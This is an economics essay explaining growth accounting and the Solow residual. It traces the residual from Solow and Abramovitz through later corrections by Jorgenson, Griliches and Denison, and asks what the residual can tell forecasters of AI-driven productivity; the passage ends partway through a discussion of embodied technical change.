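# The Solow residual as a question: what an unexplained growth term can tell forecasters of AI-driven productivity

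## Growth accounting and how the Solow residual is calculated

Growth accounting splits the growth of an economy's output into parts due to measured inputs and a part left over. The measured inputs are capital (machines, buildings, software) and labor (hours of work). The leftover part, called the Solow residual, is output growth minus the growth of capital and labor, each weighted by its share of income. It is named after the economist Robert Solow, who tied this calculation to a theory of production in 1957. Statistical agencies publish it as the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined inputs.

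In 2025 the output of US private nonfarm businesses grew by 2.6 percent and their combined inputs by 1.7 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026). Subtracting input growth from output growth leaves a residual of 0.8 percent (the figures differ by a tenth because of rounding). Growth in measured inputs therefore did not explain nearly a third of that year's output growth. Because the residual is what remains after a subtraction, one early student of the subject called it a measure of ignorance. Economists nonetheless often interpret it as the effect of better technology, which is why it interests forecasters of AI's economic effects.

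### From a production function to a subtraction

Solow began with a production function, an equation for the output that an economy can make from given inputs:

Q = A(t) × f(K, L)

Here Q is output, K is the capital stock and L is hours of labor. The function f describes how output depends on the two inputs, and A(t) is a multiplier that can change over time. If A rises by 1 percent, the same machines and hours yield 1 percent more output. Growth in K or L moves the economy along f, while growth in A raises output at every combination of K and L.

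Differentiating with respect to time gives three terms, one for each thing that can change:

dQ/dt = f × dA/dt + A × (∂f/∂K) × dK/dt + A × (∂f/∂L) × dL/dt

Dividing by Q turns these changes into growth rates. Since Q equals A × f, the first term becomes the growth rate of A. The other two become growth rates of capital and labor, each with a multiplier in front:

growth of Q = growth of A + (e_K × growth of K) + (e_L × growth of L)

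The multipliers e_K and e_L are elasticities. If e_K is 0.3, then 1 percent more capital, with hours unchanged, raises output by 0.3 percent.

Nobody can look up an elasticity in the national accounts, and Barro (1998), in *Notes on Growth Accounting*, calls the equation impractical in this form. The way out is to suppose that businesses rent capital up to the point where one more unit brings in exactly what it costs. The extra output from a unit of capital then equals its rental price, r, in units of output. The elasticity e_K becomes rK/Q, which is simply the share of all income that goes to the owners of capital. By the same reasoning e_L becomes labor's share. Moving the input terms to the other side gives the growth-accounting formula:

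residual = growth of output − (capital share × growth of capital) − (labor share × growth of labor)

Statisticians can measure everything on the right side of the equation. In *Growth Accounting*, Hulten (2009) considers this Solow's great contribution. Other economists had already fitted production functions with a time trend. Solow showed that wages and rental prices give the slope of the function at the point where the economy is, so the calculation doesn't require knowing the function's shape. But the estimate holds only along the path the economy actually took.

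In a hypothetical economy, capital earns 30 percent of income and labor earns 70 percent. Over one year, output grows by 4 percent, capital by 5 percent and hours worked by 1 percent. Capital accounts for 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 percentage points of growth and labor for 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 points. The residual is 4 − 1.5 − 0.7 = 1.8 percentage points.

The weights affect the residual considerably, and they change over time. Nordqvist (2026) reported in *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* that labor's share of US nonfarm business output fell to 52.9 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest in a series that begins in 1947. With weights of 0.47 for capital and 0.53 for labor, the invented economy's residual drops from 1.8 to about 1.1 percent, although its output, machines and hours are the same as before. Researchers therefore let the weights change from period to period. Barro explains that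 they usually average the income shares at the start and end of each period.

### Solow's calculation for 1909–49

If the two income shares add up to one, the formula has a shorter version in amounts per hour:

residual = growth of output per hour − (capital share × growth of capital per hour)

Solow applied this version to the US private nonfarm economy in his 1957 article, *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function*. He used annual data from 1909 to 1949 on output per man-hour, capital per man-hour and capital's share of income. For each year, he multiplied the growth of capital per man-hour by capital's share and subtracted the result from the growth of output per man-hour, which gave him the growth rate of A. He set A at 1 for 1909 and built the rest of the series from these annual rates. *The Aggregate Production Function and Solow's "Three Denials"* (Felipe and McCombie,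 2024) goes through the procedure in detail. By 1949 A had reached 1.809, a rise of about 1.5 percent a year.

Over the same forty years, output per man-hour rose from $0.623 to $1.275 in constant prices. To see how much of this came from capital, Solow divided $1.275 by 1.809, the final value of A, and got $0.705. That is what an hour of work would have produced in 1949 with the capital of 1949 but the A of 1909. Extra capital per hour thus raised output from 62.3 cents to 70.5 cents, which is about 8 cents of the total gain of about 65 cents. The other 57 cents, or seven-eighths, came from the residual.

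The fraction depends somewhat on the order of the steps. If A rises first, while capital per hour stays at its 1909 level, an hour of work yields 0.623 × 1.809 = $1.127, and the residual accounts for 50 of the 65 cents, or 77 percent. Part of the gain belongs to both causes because they multiply each other. Annual growth rates avoid this overlap, and by that measure the residual supplied about 1.5 of 1.8 percentage points a year, or 83 percent. Capital per hour explains less than a quarter of the rise by any of these methods, and Solow still called the result "startling" thirty years later.

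### What the subtraction assumes

Anyone can carry out the subtraction. Reading the answer as growth in A takes three assumptions.

One assumption is that inputs earn their marginal products. A marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of an input when nothing else changes. If a business pays $30 for an hour of work, the last hour it buys should add $30 of output. Competition is supposed to bring this about, because a firm that gained more than $30 from another hour would hire more, and one that gained less would cut back. Without this assumption, an input's income share cannot stand in for its elasticity. If capital's true elasticity in the invented economy were 0.4 and labor's 0.6, while the income shares stayed at 0.3 and 0.7, the correct residual would be 4 − 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 percent, and the published residual of 1.8 percent would be too high.

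Solow also needed constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both capital and labor exactly doubles output. Payments at marginal product then use up the whole value of output, which is why the capital and labor shares can add up to one. If doubling the inputs more than doubled output, an economy could have a positive residual by growing larger, even if its technology hadn't changed.

The remaining assumption is that the accounts include all inputs and measure their quality correctly. An hour of a surgeon's work and an hour of a trainee's don't add the same amount to output. To allow for this, the Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts hours by the age, education and sex of the worker and weights each group by its share of the total wage bill. In 2025 private nonfarm hours rose by 0.4 percent, but labor input, which includes this adjustment, rose by 1.1 percent. Barro points out that leaving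 out improvements in the quality of the workforce makes the residual too large. Solow counted plain man-hours, so his residual of seven-eighths includes the effect of forty years of extra schooling.

Hulten doubts that anyone fully meets this condition, so he slightly prefers the name "multifactor productivity" to "total factor productivity", which presumes a complete count. In November 2021, the Bureau of Labor Statistics switched from "multifactor" to "total factor" to make its data easier to find. The two names mean the same thing, and the Bureau did not change its method.

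Under competition and constant returns, the residual measures the pure shift of the production function, as Hall (1989) put it in *Invariance Properties of Solow's Productivity Residual*. When these assumptions fail, the residual also includes effects other than technology.

There is a more radical objection, which is that the formula would hold even if no production function existed. Felipe and McCombie start from the fact that the value of output equals, by definition, all wages plus all profits. Write that identity in growth rates, move the growth of capital and labor to one side, and the result is:

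residual = (labor share × growth of the wage rate) + (capital share × growth of the profit rate)

The accounting identity holds in any economy, competitive or not, so a close fit between the formula and the data is no evidence for the theory behind it. Felipe and McCombie also argue that Solow should not have found his result startling. The US profit rate was roughly constant over his period, and labor's share was around 0.70 to 0.75. Given those two facts, the identity implies that the residual must be about three-quarters of the growth of output per worker.

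The algebra is correct, but "has to" is too strong, because no accounting rule keeps the profit rate constant. If American businesses had only added more machines of the old kind, then under standard theory the return on each machine would have fallen, and the residual would have stayed close to zero. The steady profit rate is a finding about the American economy in those decades, and it needs explaining as much as the residual does. The objection is still right that growth accounts cannot be used to verify their own assumptions, so evidence that inputs earn their marginal products has to come from somewhere else.

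Barro uses the same identity to derive a second way to calculate the residual, from the weighted growth of wages and returns on capital. These can keep rising only if the same inputs yield more output. The economist Chang-Tai Hsieh applied this method to the fast-growing economies of East Asia. For Singapore, it gave a residual of 2.2 percent a year, while the usual method, which uses quantities of capital and labor, gave about zero. With consistent data the two methods must agree, so some of the data had to be wrong. Hsieh thought the official statistics had greatly overstated the growth of Singapore's capital stock.

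### Labor productivity, capital deepening and the residual

"Productivity" in headlines usually means labor productivity, which is output per hour worked. An example is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, which covers the year to the third quarter of 2026. Labor productivity can rise because the residual is positive or because capital per hour worked grows, which is called capital deepening.

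Suppose the invented economy has 3,000 units of capital and uses 100 hours of work to make 1,000 units of output, or 10 per hour. Over the next year businesses add 300 units of the same kind of capital. Hours stay at 100 and output rises to 1,030, so labor productivity rises by 3 percent, to 10.3 units per hour. But capital grew by 10 percent and earns 30 percent of income, so the added equipment explains the entire gain, and the residual is 3 − (0.3 × 10) − (0.7 × 0) = 0.

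US labor productivity in private nonfarm business grew by 2.2 percent in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.9 points of this to capital deepening (which it calls "capital intensity"), 0.4 to a more skilled and experienced workforce, and 0.8 to TFP. In 2024 labor productivity grew by 3.0 percent, with 1.1 points from capital deepening, 0.3 from the workforce and 1.5 from TFP. Most of the slowdown was therefore in the residual, which can't be seen from the headline growth rates alone.

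The word "residual" can also mislead readers who know it from statistics. In a regression, a residual is the gap between an observation and the line fitted to the data. With the usual method and an intercept in the equation, these gaps average zero by construction. Barro notes that one could do growth accounting this way, by regressing output growth on the growth of capital and labor. The intercept would then correspond to average growth in A, and the error term would be the remaining variation around that average. This approach doesn't require the assumption that inputs earn their marginal products. But businesses may invest more when technology improves, in which case the estimated effect of capital will include some of technology's effect. Errors in the capital data also distort the estimates. Economists usually prefer to calculate the residual by direct subtraction.

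The Solow residual does not tend to average zero. For US private nonfarm business, it averaged 1.0 percent a year between 2019 and 2025. Individual years varied much more. The residual was 3.9 percent in 2021 and −1.1 percent in 2022, according to *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) from FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service.

Errors in measuring output or inputs also become errors in the residual. In December 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) raised its estimate of 2024 TFP growth in private business from 1.3 to 1.5 percent without any new information about technology. Updated source data had raised measured output growth from 2.9 to 3.0 percent and lowered measured growth in combined inputs from 1.6 to 1.4 percent.

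## Why the residual was called a question

A popular online encyclopedia's article on the Solow residual calls it "a question rather than an answer". The article gives no source, and Solow is not known to have used those words. Moses Abramovitz, an economist at Stanford, had already published the idea in 1956, a year before Solow's article. He also called the residual a measure of ignorance.

Others had noticed the residual before either man. *The Discovery of the Residual* (Griliches 1995) traces the concept back to Morris Copeland in 1937, and *Total Factor Productivity* (Hulten 2001) credits George Stigler with the first calculation, in 1947. The historian Ibanca Anand cites Solomon Fabricant's 1954 estimate that US national income grew by 1.9 percent a year between 1870 and 1950, while combined inputs grew by only 0.3 percent (both evidently per head). So by the mid-1950s economists knew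 that the growth of inputs left most of the growth in American incomes unexplained, but it was less clear how they should interpret this.

### Abramovitz's result

Abramovitz wanted to know how much of US growth since the Civil War came from using more labor and capital, and how much from getting more out of each unit. *Resource and Output Trends in the United States Since 1870* (Abramovitz, 1956) compares the average for 1869–78 with the average for 1944–53, because ten-year averages remove most of the business cycle. Net national product, which is output minus the wear on capital, rose about thirteenfold. Population more than tripled, so net product per head roughly quadrupled, growing by 1.9 percent a year.

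Labor couldn't explain the increase. A larger part of the population was in the labor force by the end, but the working week had shrunk by about a quarter, and hours of work per head fell by 6 percent. Capital per head roughly tripled. To combine the two, Abramovitz gave labor three times the weight of capital, in line with their incomes. If the early decade serves as the base, inputs per head in 1944–53 were

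(0.75 × 0.94) + (0.25 × 2.97) ≈ 1.45

times their starting level. Abramovitz's own figure is a rise of 44 percent. Dividing the growth of output by the growth of inputs, 3.97 by 1.44, gives 2.76, so productivity rose by about 175 percent.

In Abramovitz's preferred calculation, which used the 1920s as the base, inputs per head rose by only 14 percent and productivity by about 250 percent. The productivity gain is larger than with the earlier base because capital had become cheaper relative to labor, so the later base gives each unit of capital less weight. He thought the earlier base's figure of 175 percent was too low, since anyone who weights inputs by early prices should also value output at early prices, which would probably make measured output grow faster. The choice of base matters little for his main finding. Of the 1.9 percent annual growth in product per head, productivity accounts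 for about 1.4 points with the earlier base and 1.7 with the later one.

Abramovitz found this "surprising" and thought it should sober students of economic growth. They knew little about what makes productivity rise, so the more growth they attributed to productivity, the less of it they could claim to understand. He therefore called the result "some sort of measure of our ignorance about the causes of economic growth" and an indication of where economists should concentrate their attention.

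Abramovitz did not think all of the gap was real productivity growth. The usual statistics left out spending on health, training and research, and a much bigger economy probably gained from more specialized work. Even after fully allowing for such things, he expected "a huge area to be explained". He saw the central problem as finding out what determines how fast opportunities to raise efficiency appear and how fast people take them up. Separating inputs from productivity doesn't solve that problem, but he wrote that the chief excuse for doing it was "to pose this problem as clearly as possible", which comes very close to calling the residual a question.

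He was just as careful about the future. Output per man-hour had grown at a fairly constant rate since the 1880s, and he considered this steadiness perhaps the most significant single fact in the record. But he wrote that perhaps the most significant open question was whether the steady rate reflected an undiminished capacity to raise efficiency in the future.

One reason for caution was that growth seemed to come in waves of about twenty years. Between 1873 and 1926, output per worker grew about five times as fast in the upswings as in the downswings. Abramovitz suspected that these waves were mainly surges in productivity and in the supply of labor and capital, not just changes in unemployment. If so, anyone projecting output ten or twenty years ahead would have to know which phase of the wave the economy was in, and he said nobody could yet tell. He also admitted that wars or the smoothing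 of the data might have produced the waves by accident.

### How the gap came to be called technical change

Solow's name for the residual, "technical change", sounds much more like a finding than a question. But his 1957 article defined the term as shorthand for "any kind of shift in the production function". *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?* (Rosenberg and Stern, 2012) quotes this definition. Under it, a better engine, a better-organized warehouse and a better-educated workforce all count as technical change. Education is included because Solow counted hours of work without regard to schooling.

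The definition is candid, but the words ordinarily mean something much narrower, which could mislead a reader who forgets the definition. Rosenberg and Stern contrast Solow's model, which treated the growth of technology as given from outside the economy, with Abramovitz's doubts about what the number contained. In a review of a 1962 book by the growth accountant Edward Denison, Abramovitz called the residual "the grand legatee of all the errors of estimate" in the figures for output and inputs. A legatee is an heir, so he meant that every mistake in those figures ends up in the residual.

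Zvi Griliches had spent much of his career trying to explain the residual when he gave his 1994 presidential address to the American Economic Association, *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint*. He said the pioneers saw the large residual as an embarrassment. By attributing it to technical change, he wrote, they turned it, "perhaps inadvertently", from a gap in understanding into a method for measuring technology. Anand goes further, arguing that economists often relabeled the residual "total-factor productivity" or "technical change" to avoid seeming ignorant.

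That charge seems fair only for "technical change", which suggests a cause when the subtraction supplies no evidence for one. "Total factor productivity" describes a ratio of output to inputs without implying why it rises. Solow (2001), in *After "Technical Progress and the Aggregate Production Function"*, speaks of "whittling away at the residual" and counts it as progress whenever researchers can assign part of the residual to a measurable input or to a correction of measured output.

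The name mattered because people based expectations on it. Griliches recalls that by the 1960s economists mostly agreed that growth came mainly from better-trained workers, better equipment, research and science. They recommended more investment in education and research, and hoped that the recent rates of "technical change" would continue. But productivity growth slowed sharply from about 1974, or perhaps from 1968. Twenty years later it had not fully recovered, and Griliches found none of the many explanations very convincing.

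Growth accounting also places most of the US slowdown since 2004 in the residual, as Boppart and Li point out in *Productivity slowdown*, subtitled "reducing the measure of our ignorance". The accounts don't explain the slowdown, so they have to look to theories of innovation and competition between firms.

### Is the size of the residual a forecast?

Abramovitz never laid out his caution as a formal argument, but it amounts to something like this:

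1. Economists find the residual by subtracting the contribution of measured inputs from growth.
2. This subtraction gives the size of the unexplained part but not its cause.
3. To forecast the unexplained part, one needs either a known cause or evidence that it will persist.

Therefore the size of the residual is not, by itself, a forecast.

The first premise is true by construction. The alternative method, based on wages and returns on capital, avoids the subtraction, but a rise in wages doesn't show why an hour of work has become more valuable.

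The second premise is too strong if it means that the residual carries no information about causes. If Solow's assumptions hold, a positive residual shows that the economy got more from given inputs, so growth in inputs alone cannot explain the rise in output. But those assumptions are doubtful. Under competition and constant returns, an event that changes demand but not technology, such as a jump in military orders, should not change the residual. Hall tested this prediction in *Invariance Properties of Solow's Productivity Residual* and found that it failed in many industries.

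Even a real shift of the production function can have many causes. Solow thought that research and development (R&D) was the largest ultimate source of productivity growth, but that much also came from experienced production workers and from management decisions about design and product mix. Hulten notes that statisticians usually count the workers and equipment used in R&D among the inputs already, so Solow's shift term captures only the improvements that cost nothing. The residual can therefore include gains unrelated to technology and omit some that technology produced.

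Two hypothetical economies each have a residual of 1 percent. In one, firms are adopting a better production method. In the other, nothing has improved, but statisticians have underestimated the growth of capital by 3.3 percentage points. Because capital earns 30 percent of income, this error creates a residual of about 1 percent. The first residual may continue for years as the method spreads, but the second will disappear when the statisticians correct their data.

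Economists need other evidence to tell such cases apart, and that evidence can be fragile. Griliches compared productivity growth across about 140 US manufacturing industries with their R&D spending as a share of sales. If R&D causes productivity growth, industries that do more of it should have larger residuals. For 1973–89, the comparison implied an excess return on R&D of about 36 percent a year, but only 13 percent when he left out one industry, computers. The difference came partly from price statistics, because the official index for computers accounted for their rapid improvement while the indexes for most other high-technology goods did not. After Griliches adjusted the data on electronic components and drugs, the estimate without computers for 1978–89 rose from about 12 to 35 percent.

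A better second premise would be that the size of the residual can rule out causes too small to explain most of it, but is not enough to distinguish among the rest. Griliches, for example, judged that the measured effects of R&D were real but too small to account for most of the residual.

The third premise allows a forecast to rest on either a known cause or a record of regular behavior. People used a long record of the tides to predict them well before anyone could explain them. A forecaster who knows nothing about the cause of the residual may still use the average of past residuals, and often there is no better choice. That forecast assumes the average will persist, and the forecaster needs some reason to believe it will.

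Meeting the requirement also doesn't guarantee success. Knowing a cause of past growth helps forecasters only if they can estimate how that cause will develop. Schooling raised productivity in the past, for example, but forecasting its future effect requires an estimate of how much more schooling there will be. Economists in the 1960s had a list of plausible causes and decades of strong growth to draw on, and the slowdown of the 1970s still surprised them. How well past growth predicts future growth is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how long the record is and how often the growth rate has shifted.

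So the argument holds with the second premise weakened, but its conclusion applies only to the size of a residual taken alone. The US residual for 2021 was 3.9 percent, and a 2022 forecast equal to it would have been wrong by five percentage points. A series covering many decades also shows how much the residual varies and whether high values tend to last, and the argument gives no reason to ignore that information.

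### What Solow's calculation did answer

Growth accounting turned up more than a puzzle. In the 1950s many economists believed that the way to grow faster was to save and invest more. Their model, from Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, assumed that each unit of output needs a fixed amount of capital. If an economy needs 4 units of capital per unit of annual output and saves 10 percent of its income, its capital and output can grow by 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 percent a year, as long as it has spare workers. Doubling the saving rate doubles growth to 5 percent. In *Growth Theory and After*, Solow (1987) recalls that writers on economic development often recommended this, and that it seemed implausible to him.

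Solow's calculation gave good reason to doubt that American growth came mainly from accumulating more machines. Extra capital per hour accounted for about an eighth of growth, less than he had expected. The broad result survived three decades of refinement. For 1929–82, Denison credited capital with 12 percent of the growth in business output and the advance of knowledge with 34 percent.

The argument about forecasting doesn't invalidate this answer. But the answer concerns capital, which growth accountants measure, so they can give it without knowing what the residual consists of. It also covers only capital's direct contribution, meaning the output that extra capital adds when technology stays the same.

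Solow worried almost at once that his 1957 model had understated the importance of investment, because much new technology can enter production only as new equipment. Suppose that an airline replaces ten propeller planes with ten jets, and that statisticians count both fleets as the same amount of capital. Measured capital hasn't grown, so the whole improvement goes into the residual, even though it depended entirely on buying the jets. By 1958 Solow had a model in which all technical progress entered production through new equipment, an effect he called "embodiment".

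The early evidence for embodiment was disappointing, and Denison concluded that it added nothing to the explanation of growth. Some forty years after his 1957 article, Solow offered reasons why the effect might exist without showing up. It works by changing the average age of equipment, which barely changes when investment is steady. Firms can also fit some new technology to old machines at little cost.

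Edward Wolff found more encouraging evidence in seven large economies between 1880 and 1979, where the countries that invested fastest also had the fastest growth in total factor productivity. Solow liked the embodiment reading of this result, that new technology enters production through new equipment, but he noted that causation could run the other way, because investment is most profitable where technology is advancing. A third factor, such as good conditions for entrepreneurs, could also explain both.

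Later work approached the problem through prices. If the price of equipment of constant quality falls relative to the price of consumer goods, either machines have become cheaper to make or each machine does more, and in both cases society gains only by investing. Solow reported that, by this measure, the technology that arrives through investment had improved by nearly 4 percent a year since the war, with no sign of a slowdown after 1973. The effect on output was much smaller. The estimate depends heavily on measuring equipment quality correctly, and so does how growth is divided between capital and the residual. If statisticians count a jet as more capital than the propeller plane it replaces, part of the gain moves from the residual to capital, even though the airline's output is the same either way.

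## What the residual can contain besides new technology

Counting a jet as more capital than a propeller plane makes the residual smaller. In *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, Jorgenson and Griliches (1967) used corrections of this kind to test the hypothesis that accurate measures of output and inputs would leave almost no productivity growth to explain.

They started with crude figures for the US private economy from 1945 to 1965. Labor was the number of people at work, and capital was the stock of land, buildings, equipment and inventories. On these figures output grew by 3.49 percent a year, and the residual was 1.60 percent. They then made five corrections, one after another:

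| Correction | Residual left (percent a year) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.60 |
| Update the weights of goods and inputs over time | 1.49 |
| Use different price indexes for buildings, equipment and inventories | 1.41 |
| Allow for the hours that people work and machines run | 0.96 |
| Weight capital by its rental value, not its purchase price | 0.58 |
| Weight workers by the usual pay at their level of schooling | 0.10 |

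Growth in inputs now accounted for 96.7 percent of the growth in output, up from 52.4 percent. Jorgenson and Griliches argued that people have to pay for knowledge just as they pay for machines, so it should earn similar returns. They did not conclude that new knowledge was unimportant.

### Skill and the quality of capital

The schooling correction removed 0.48 percentage points from the residual. In 1963 American men with four years of college earned about 45 percent more than men who had only finished high school, so Jorgenson and Griliches counted an hour of the college-educated men's work as 45 percent more labor. As average schooling rose, labor input grew faster than hours, so counting only hours makes the residual too high.

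Changes in the workforce can also lower the residual. Denison allowed for workers' age and sex as well as their schooling. Between 1950 and 1962 the workforce shifted toward lower-paid groups, which reduced Denison's measure of labor quality by 0.15 percent a year. Leaving out this shift makes the residual too low, provided that lower pay reflects lower productivity and not discrimination.

Weighting capital by rental value removed another 0.38 points. The annual rental value of an asset is roughly

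price × (rate of return + rate of wear − rate of price increase)

When growth accountants measure capital by adding up purchase prices, the residual can include the effect of a change in the mix of capital. Suppose investors want a 10 percent return and prices are steady. A $1,000 plot of land, which doesn't wear out, has to earn $100 a year. A $1,000 machine that loses a fifth of its value each year has to earn $300 to cover that loss as well. If businesses shift money from land to machines, they get more productive services from the same total value of capital. The sum of purchase prices doesn't change, so the extra output goes into the residual.

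### Denison's objection

Denison estimated the residual at 1.37 percent a year for 1950–62, while Jorgenson and Griliches estimated it at 0.10 percent for a period starting in 1945. In *Some Major Issues in Productivity Analysis* (1969), Denison compared the two sets of estimates line by line. Part of the gap came from the choice of years. If Jorgenson and Griliches had started in 1948, their residual would have been 0.74 percent. After Denison put both estimates on the same years and definitions, they still differed by 1.01 percentage points, of which 0.58 came from the correction for machine hours.

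That correction relied on estimates by Murray Foss, who had used electricity consumption and the horsepower of motors to work out how many hours a year factory machines ran. From his data and some later figures, Jorgenson and Griliches calculated that these hours had risen by about 1.6 percent a year between 1950 and 1962. They had no such data for other kinds of capital, so they assumed the use of all capital and land had risen at the same rate. Capital and land had a weight of about 36 percent in their total input, and 0.36 × 1.6 gives the 0.58 points.

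Denison estimated that factory machinery with electric motors made up at most 1.4 percent of total input. The correction would have been about 0.03 points if applied only to this machinery. Jorgenson and Griliches had also applied it to houses, offices and farmland, and Denison asked about farmland, "have the seasons changed?" He thought even the figure for factories was too high, because part of it reflected the recovery from 1939, a depression year.

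Denison also doubted that longer machine hours always mean more capital input. In his example, two industries each own $1 million of equipment and earn 10 percent on it. One runs its machines for 120 hours a week and the other for 40. If $500,000 of equipment moves from the 40-hour industry to the 120-hour industry, total machine hours rise by 25 percent. But a dollar of equipment earns the same in both industries, so its contribution to output hasn't changed, and someone who measured capital by machine hours would report a large increase that did not occur.

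Denison was right about the machine hours, and most of the claim to have explained everything fails without them. Three decades later, Griliches (2001), in *A Perspective on What We Know About the Sources of Productivity Growth*, accepted that Denison had corrected "some of our overreaching" and that much growth had remained unexplained. In Denison's 1985 accounts, which Reed College's *Case of the Day* summarizes, national income grew by 3.89 percent a year between 1948 and 1973, and total factor productivity supplied 1.66 percentage points of that.

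The corrections for schooling and rental value have lasted much better, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics now adjusts labor input for education. By the 1990s, economists could even say that inputs explained all recent growth. Griliches took little comfort from this, because the unexplained part had disappeared in the productivity slowdown while the explained part had not become any larger.

### Utilization and surplus workers

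Machine hours are one part of utilization, or how intensively businesses use their existing workers and machines. Jorgenson and Griliches tried to measure the long-run trend in utilization, but utilization affects the residual much more over the business cycle.

Hiring and training are expensive, so in a slump many firms keep more workers than they need. Suppose a firm's output falls by 10 percent, but it cuts paid hours by only 4 percent and keeps all its machines. With a labor share of 0.7, its residual is −10 + (0.7 × 4) = −7.2 percent, although its methods are as good as before. When orders return and the same people work at full speed, the residual rises by about as much as it fell.

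Denison estimated how much changes in demand had distorted his residual. For 1950–55 the residual was 1.93 percent a year, or 1.54 percent after he adjusted for demand. For 1955–62 it was 0.97 percent, or 1.31 percent after the adjustment. Without the adjustment, productivity growth appears to have halved, but about three-quarters of the drop came from changes in demand. Over the whole period, the adjustment raised the residual only from 1.37 to 1.41 percent. A forecaster can therefore trust a long average much more than a comparison of two short periods.

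Economists can't directly observe how hard people work, so Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball inferred it from hours per worker. A firm that needs more output quickly can ask workers for longer hours or more effort, or run its machines for longer. Each option becomes more expensive the further the firm pushes it, so a firm trying to keep costs down will use all three together. If hours per worker are unusually long, effort and machine use are probably high too.

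For each industry they estimated an equation of this form:

growth of output = (γ × growth of inputs) + (β × growth of hours per worker) + growth of technology

Here γ measures returns to scale and equals 1 when they are constant, and β measures how much extra output comes from the effort and machine use that accompany longer hours. Better technology may change firms' inputs and hours, so Basu, Fernald and Kimball relied on changes in them caused by outside events, such as shifts in oil prices or military spending. They then added up the industries' technology terms to get a figure for the whole economy.

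In a hypothetical industry, output grows by 3 percent, inputs by 1 percent and hours per worker by 1 percent. The ordinary residual is 2 percent. If γ and β are both 1, utilization accounts for 1 percentage point of that, leaving 1 point for technology.

With this correction, Basu, Fernald and Kimball found that when technology improves, firms at first use less labor and invest less, while output hardly changes. The unadjusted residual gives a very different impression because it tends to rise in booms. But the method depends on a stable link between hours and effort. If firms start to meet changes in demand in a new way, the old value of β will give the wrong correction. Fernald's utilization-adjusted series for the US economy, which forecasters often consult, has the same weakness.

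### Market power and increasing returns

A firm with market power can charge more than its marginal cost, which is the cost of making one more unit. If the firm makes that unit by adding labor, marginal cost is the hourly wage divided by the output from an extra hour of work. So if the price is 25 percent above marginal cost, an extra hour produces goods that sell for 25 percent more than the wage. When wages are 60 percent of the firm's revenue, the true elasticity of output with respect to labor is 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75, but the growth accountant uses 0.6.

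Suppose this firm gets a military order and increases hours by 4 percent with the same machines. Output rises by 0.75 × 4 = 3 percent. The accountant subtracts 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 percent and finds a residual of 0.6 percent, although technology hasn't changed. When the order ends and hours fall back, the residual is about −0.6 percent.

Hall tested whether changes in demand move the residual and found that they did in many industries. *Invariance Properties of Solow's Productivity Residual* names increasing returns and market power as the leading cause, but allows that other explanations may contribute. Utilization is an obvious candidate, since a military order also puts surplus workers back to work. The test is good evidence that the residual contains more than technology, but by itself it can't show how much of the rest comes from market power and how much from utilization.

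Over longer periods, market power can make the residual too low. Growth accountants usually give capital all the income that labor doesn't receive, including any monopoly profit. In the example, capital gets a weight of 0.4 when its true elasticity, under constant returns, is 0.25. If capital grows by 4 percent a year and hours by 1 percent, the accountant subtracts 2.2 percentage points instead of the correct 1.75, which makes the residual 0.45 points too low each year.

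Increasing returns have the opposite effect in a growing economy. If 1 percent more of every input yields 1.1 percent more output, input growth of 2 percent a year creates a residual of 0.2 percent. The size of this effect remains unclear. Crafts (2008), in *Solow and Growth Accounting*, recalls that Denison removed the effect of education from the residual and then attributed about half of the remainder to economies of scale, a share he had no way to justify.

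### Shifts between industries

Output can grow without better methods if workers move to jobs where they produce more. Suppose an extra worker adds $20,000 of output a year on a farm and $40,000 in a factory, and 100 workers produce $3.6 million in total. If ten of them move from farms to factories, output rises by $200,000, or 5.6 percent. Spread over ten years, this adds about 0.5 percentage points a year to the residual, if the growth accounting treats all hours of work alike. Output stays higher afterward, but the extra growth stops once few people are left to move.

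Western Europe and Japan grew very fast between 1950 and 1973. The economic historian Angus Maddison attributed this partly to better allocation of resources, economies of scale and a shrinking technological gap with the United States. Crafts reports no agreement on the size of each effect. Another historian's method gives a considerably larger contribution from shifts between industries, and later research on convergence suggests that Maddison gave too much weight to catching up. Even without knowing the exact shares, a forecaster in 1973 could have known that growth from catching up and from workers leaving farming was limited, because the gap could close only once and the number of farm workers was finite.

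### Mismeasured output

Statisticians calculate the growth of real output by dividing spending by a price index. If a new car costs 5 percent more than last year's and is 5 percent better, its price adjusted for quality hasn't risen. A statistician who misses the improvement will mistake growth for inflation, and the residual will be too low.

In 1996 an official commission estimated that missed quality improvements made US consumer price inflation look about 0.6 percentage points a year too high. If all output prices had the same bias, true output growth and the true residual would both be about 0.6 points higher than measured. Hulten shows why one shouldn't extend such a correction too far into the past. Official figures put American income per head at $765 in 1774, in 1992 prices. If the bias had been 0.6 points in every year since, the true 1774 figure would be $202, which he finds doubtful.

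The same mistake has a different effect when the goods are machines. Machines are part of output when businesses buy them and part of capital afterward. If statisticians miss an improvement in quality, they underestimate both. Jorgenson and Griliches showed that when investment and the error both grow steadily, the residual is too high by

error in price growth × (capital's share of income − investment's share of output)

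If growth in both real investment and capital is understated by 2 percentage points a year, and capital's share of income is 0.35 and investment's share of output is 0.15, the residual is too high by 2 × (0.35 − 0.15) = 0.4 points a year. Unmeasured intangible investment, such as the work of reorganizing a firm around AI, also affects both output and capital.

A constant error in measured output doesn't spoil a forecast of measured growth, because the same error will be in next year's figures. An error can explain a slowdown only if it became larger. Griliches made this point against people who blamed the slowdown on services whose output is hard to measure. Those services had been just as hard to measure in the 1950s and 1960s, when the statistics showed their productivity growing.

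### Cheaper machines or better machines

Solow made an early estimate of embodiment, the part of technical progress that arrives only with new equipment. Crafts reports that Solow assumed each year's machines were 5 percent better than the previous year's. With an elasticity of output with respect to capital of 0.36, this improvement added 0.36 × 5 = 1.8 percentage points a year to US growth between 1929 and 1957, or about 70 percent of the growth in labor productivity.

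In 2001 Solow described two imaginary economies to show what economists can't learn from such estimates. Each has one sector that makes machines with labor alone and another that uses machines and labor to make consumer goods. In the first economy, the machines never change but take less and less labor to build. In the second, a machine always takes the same amount of labor to build, but newer machines are more productive.

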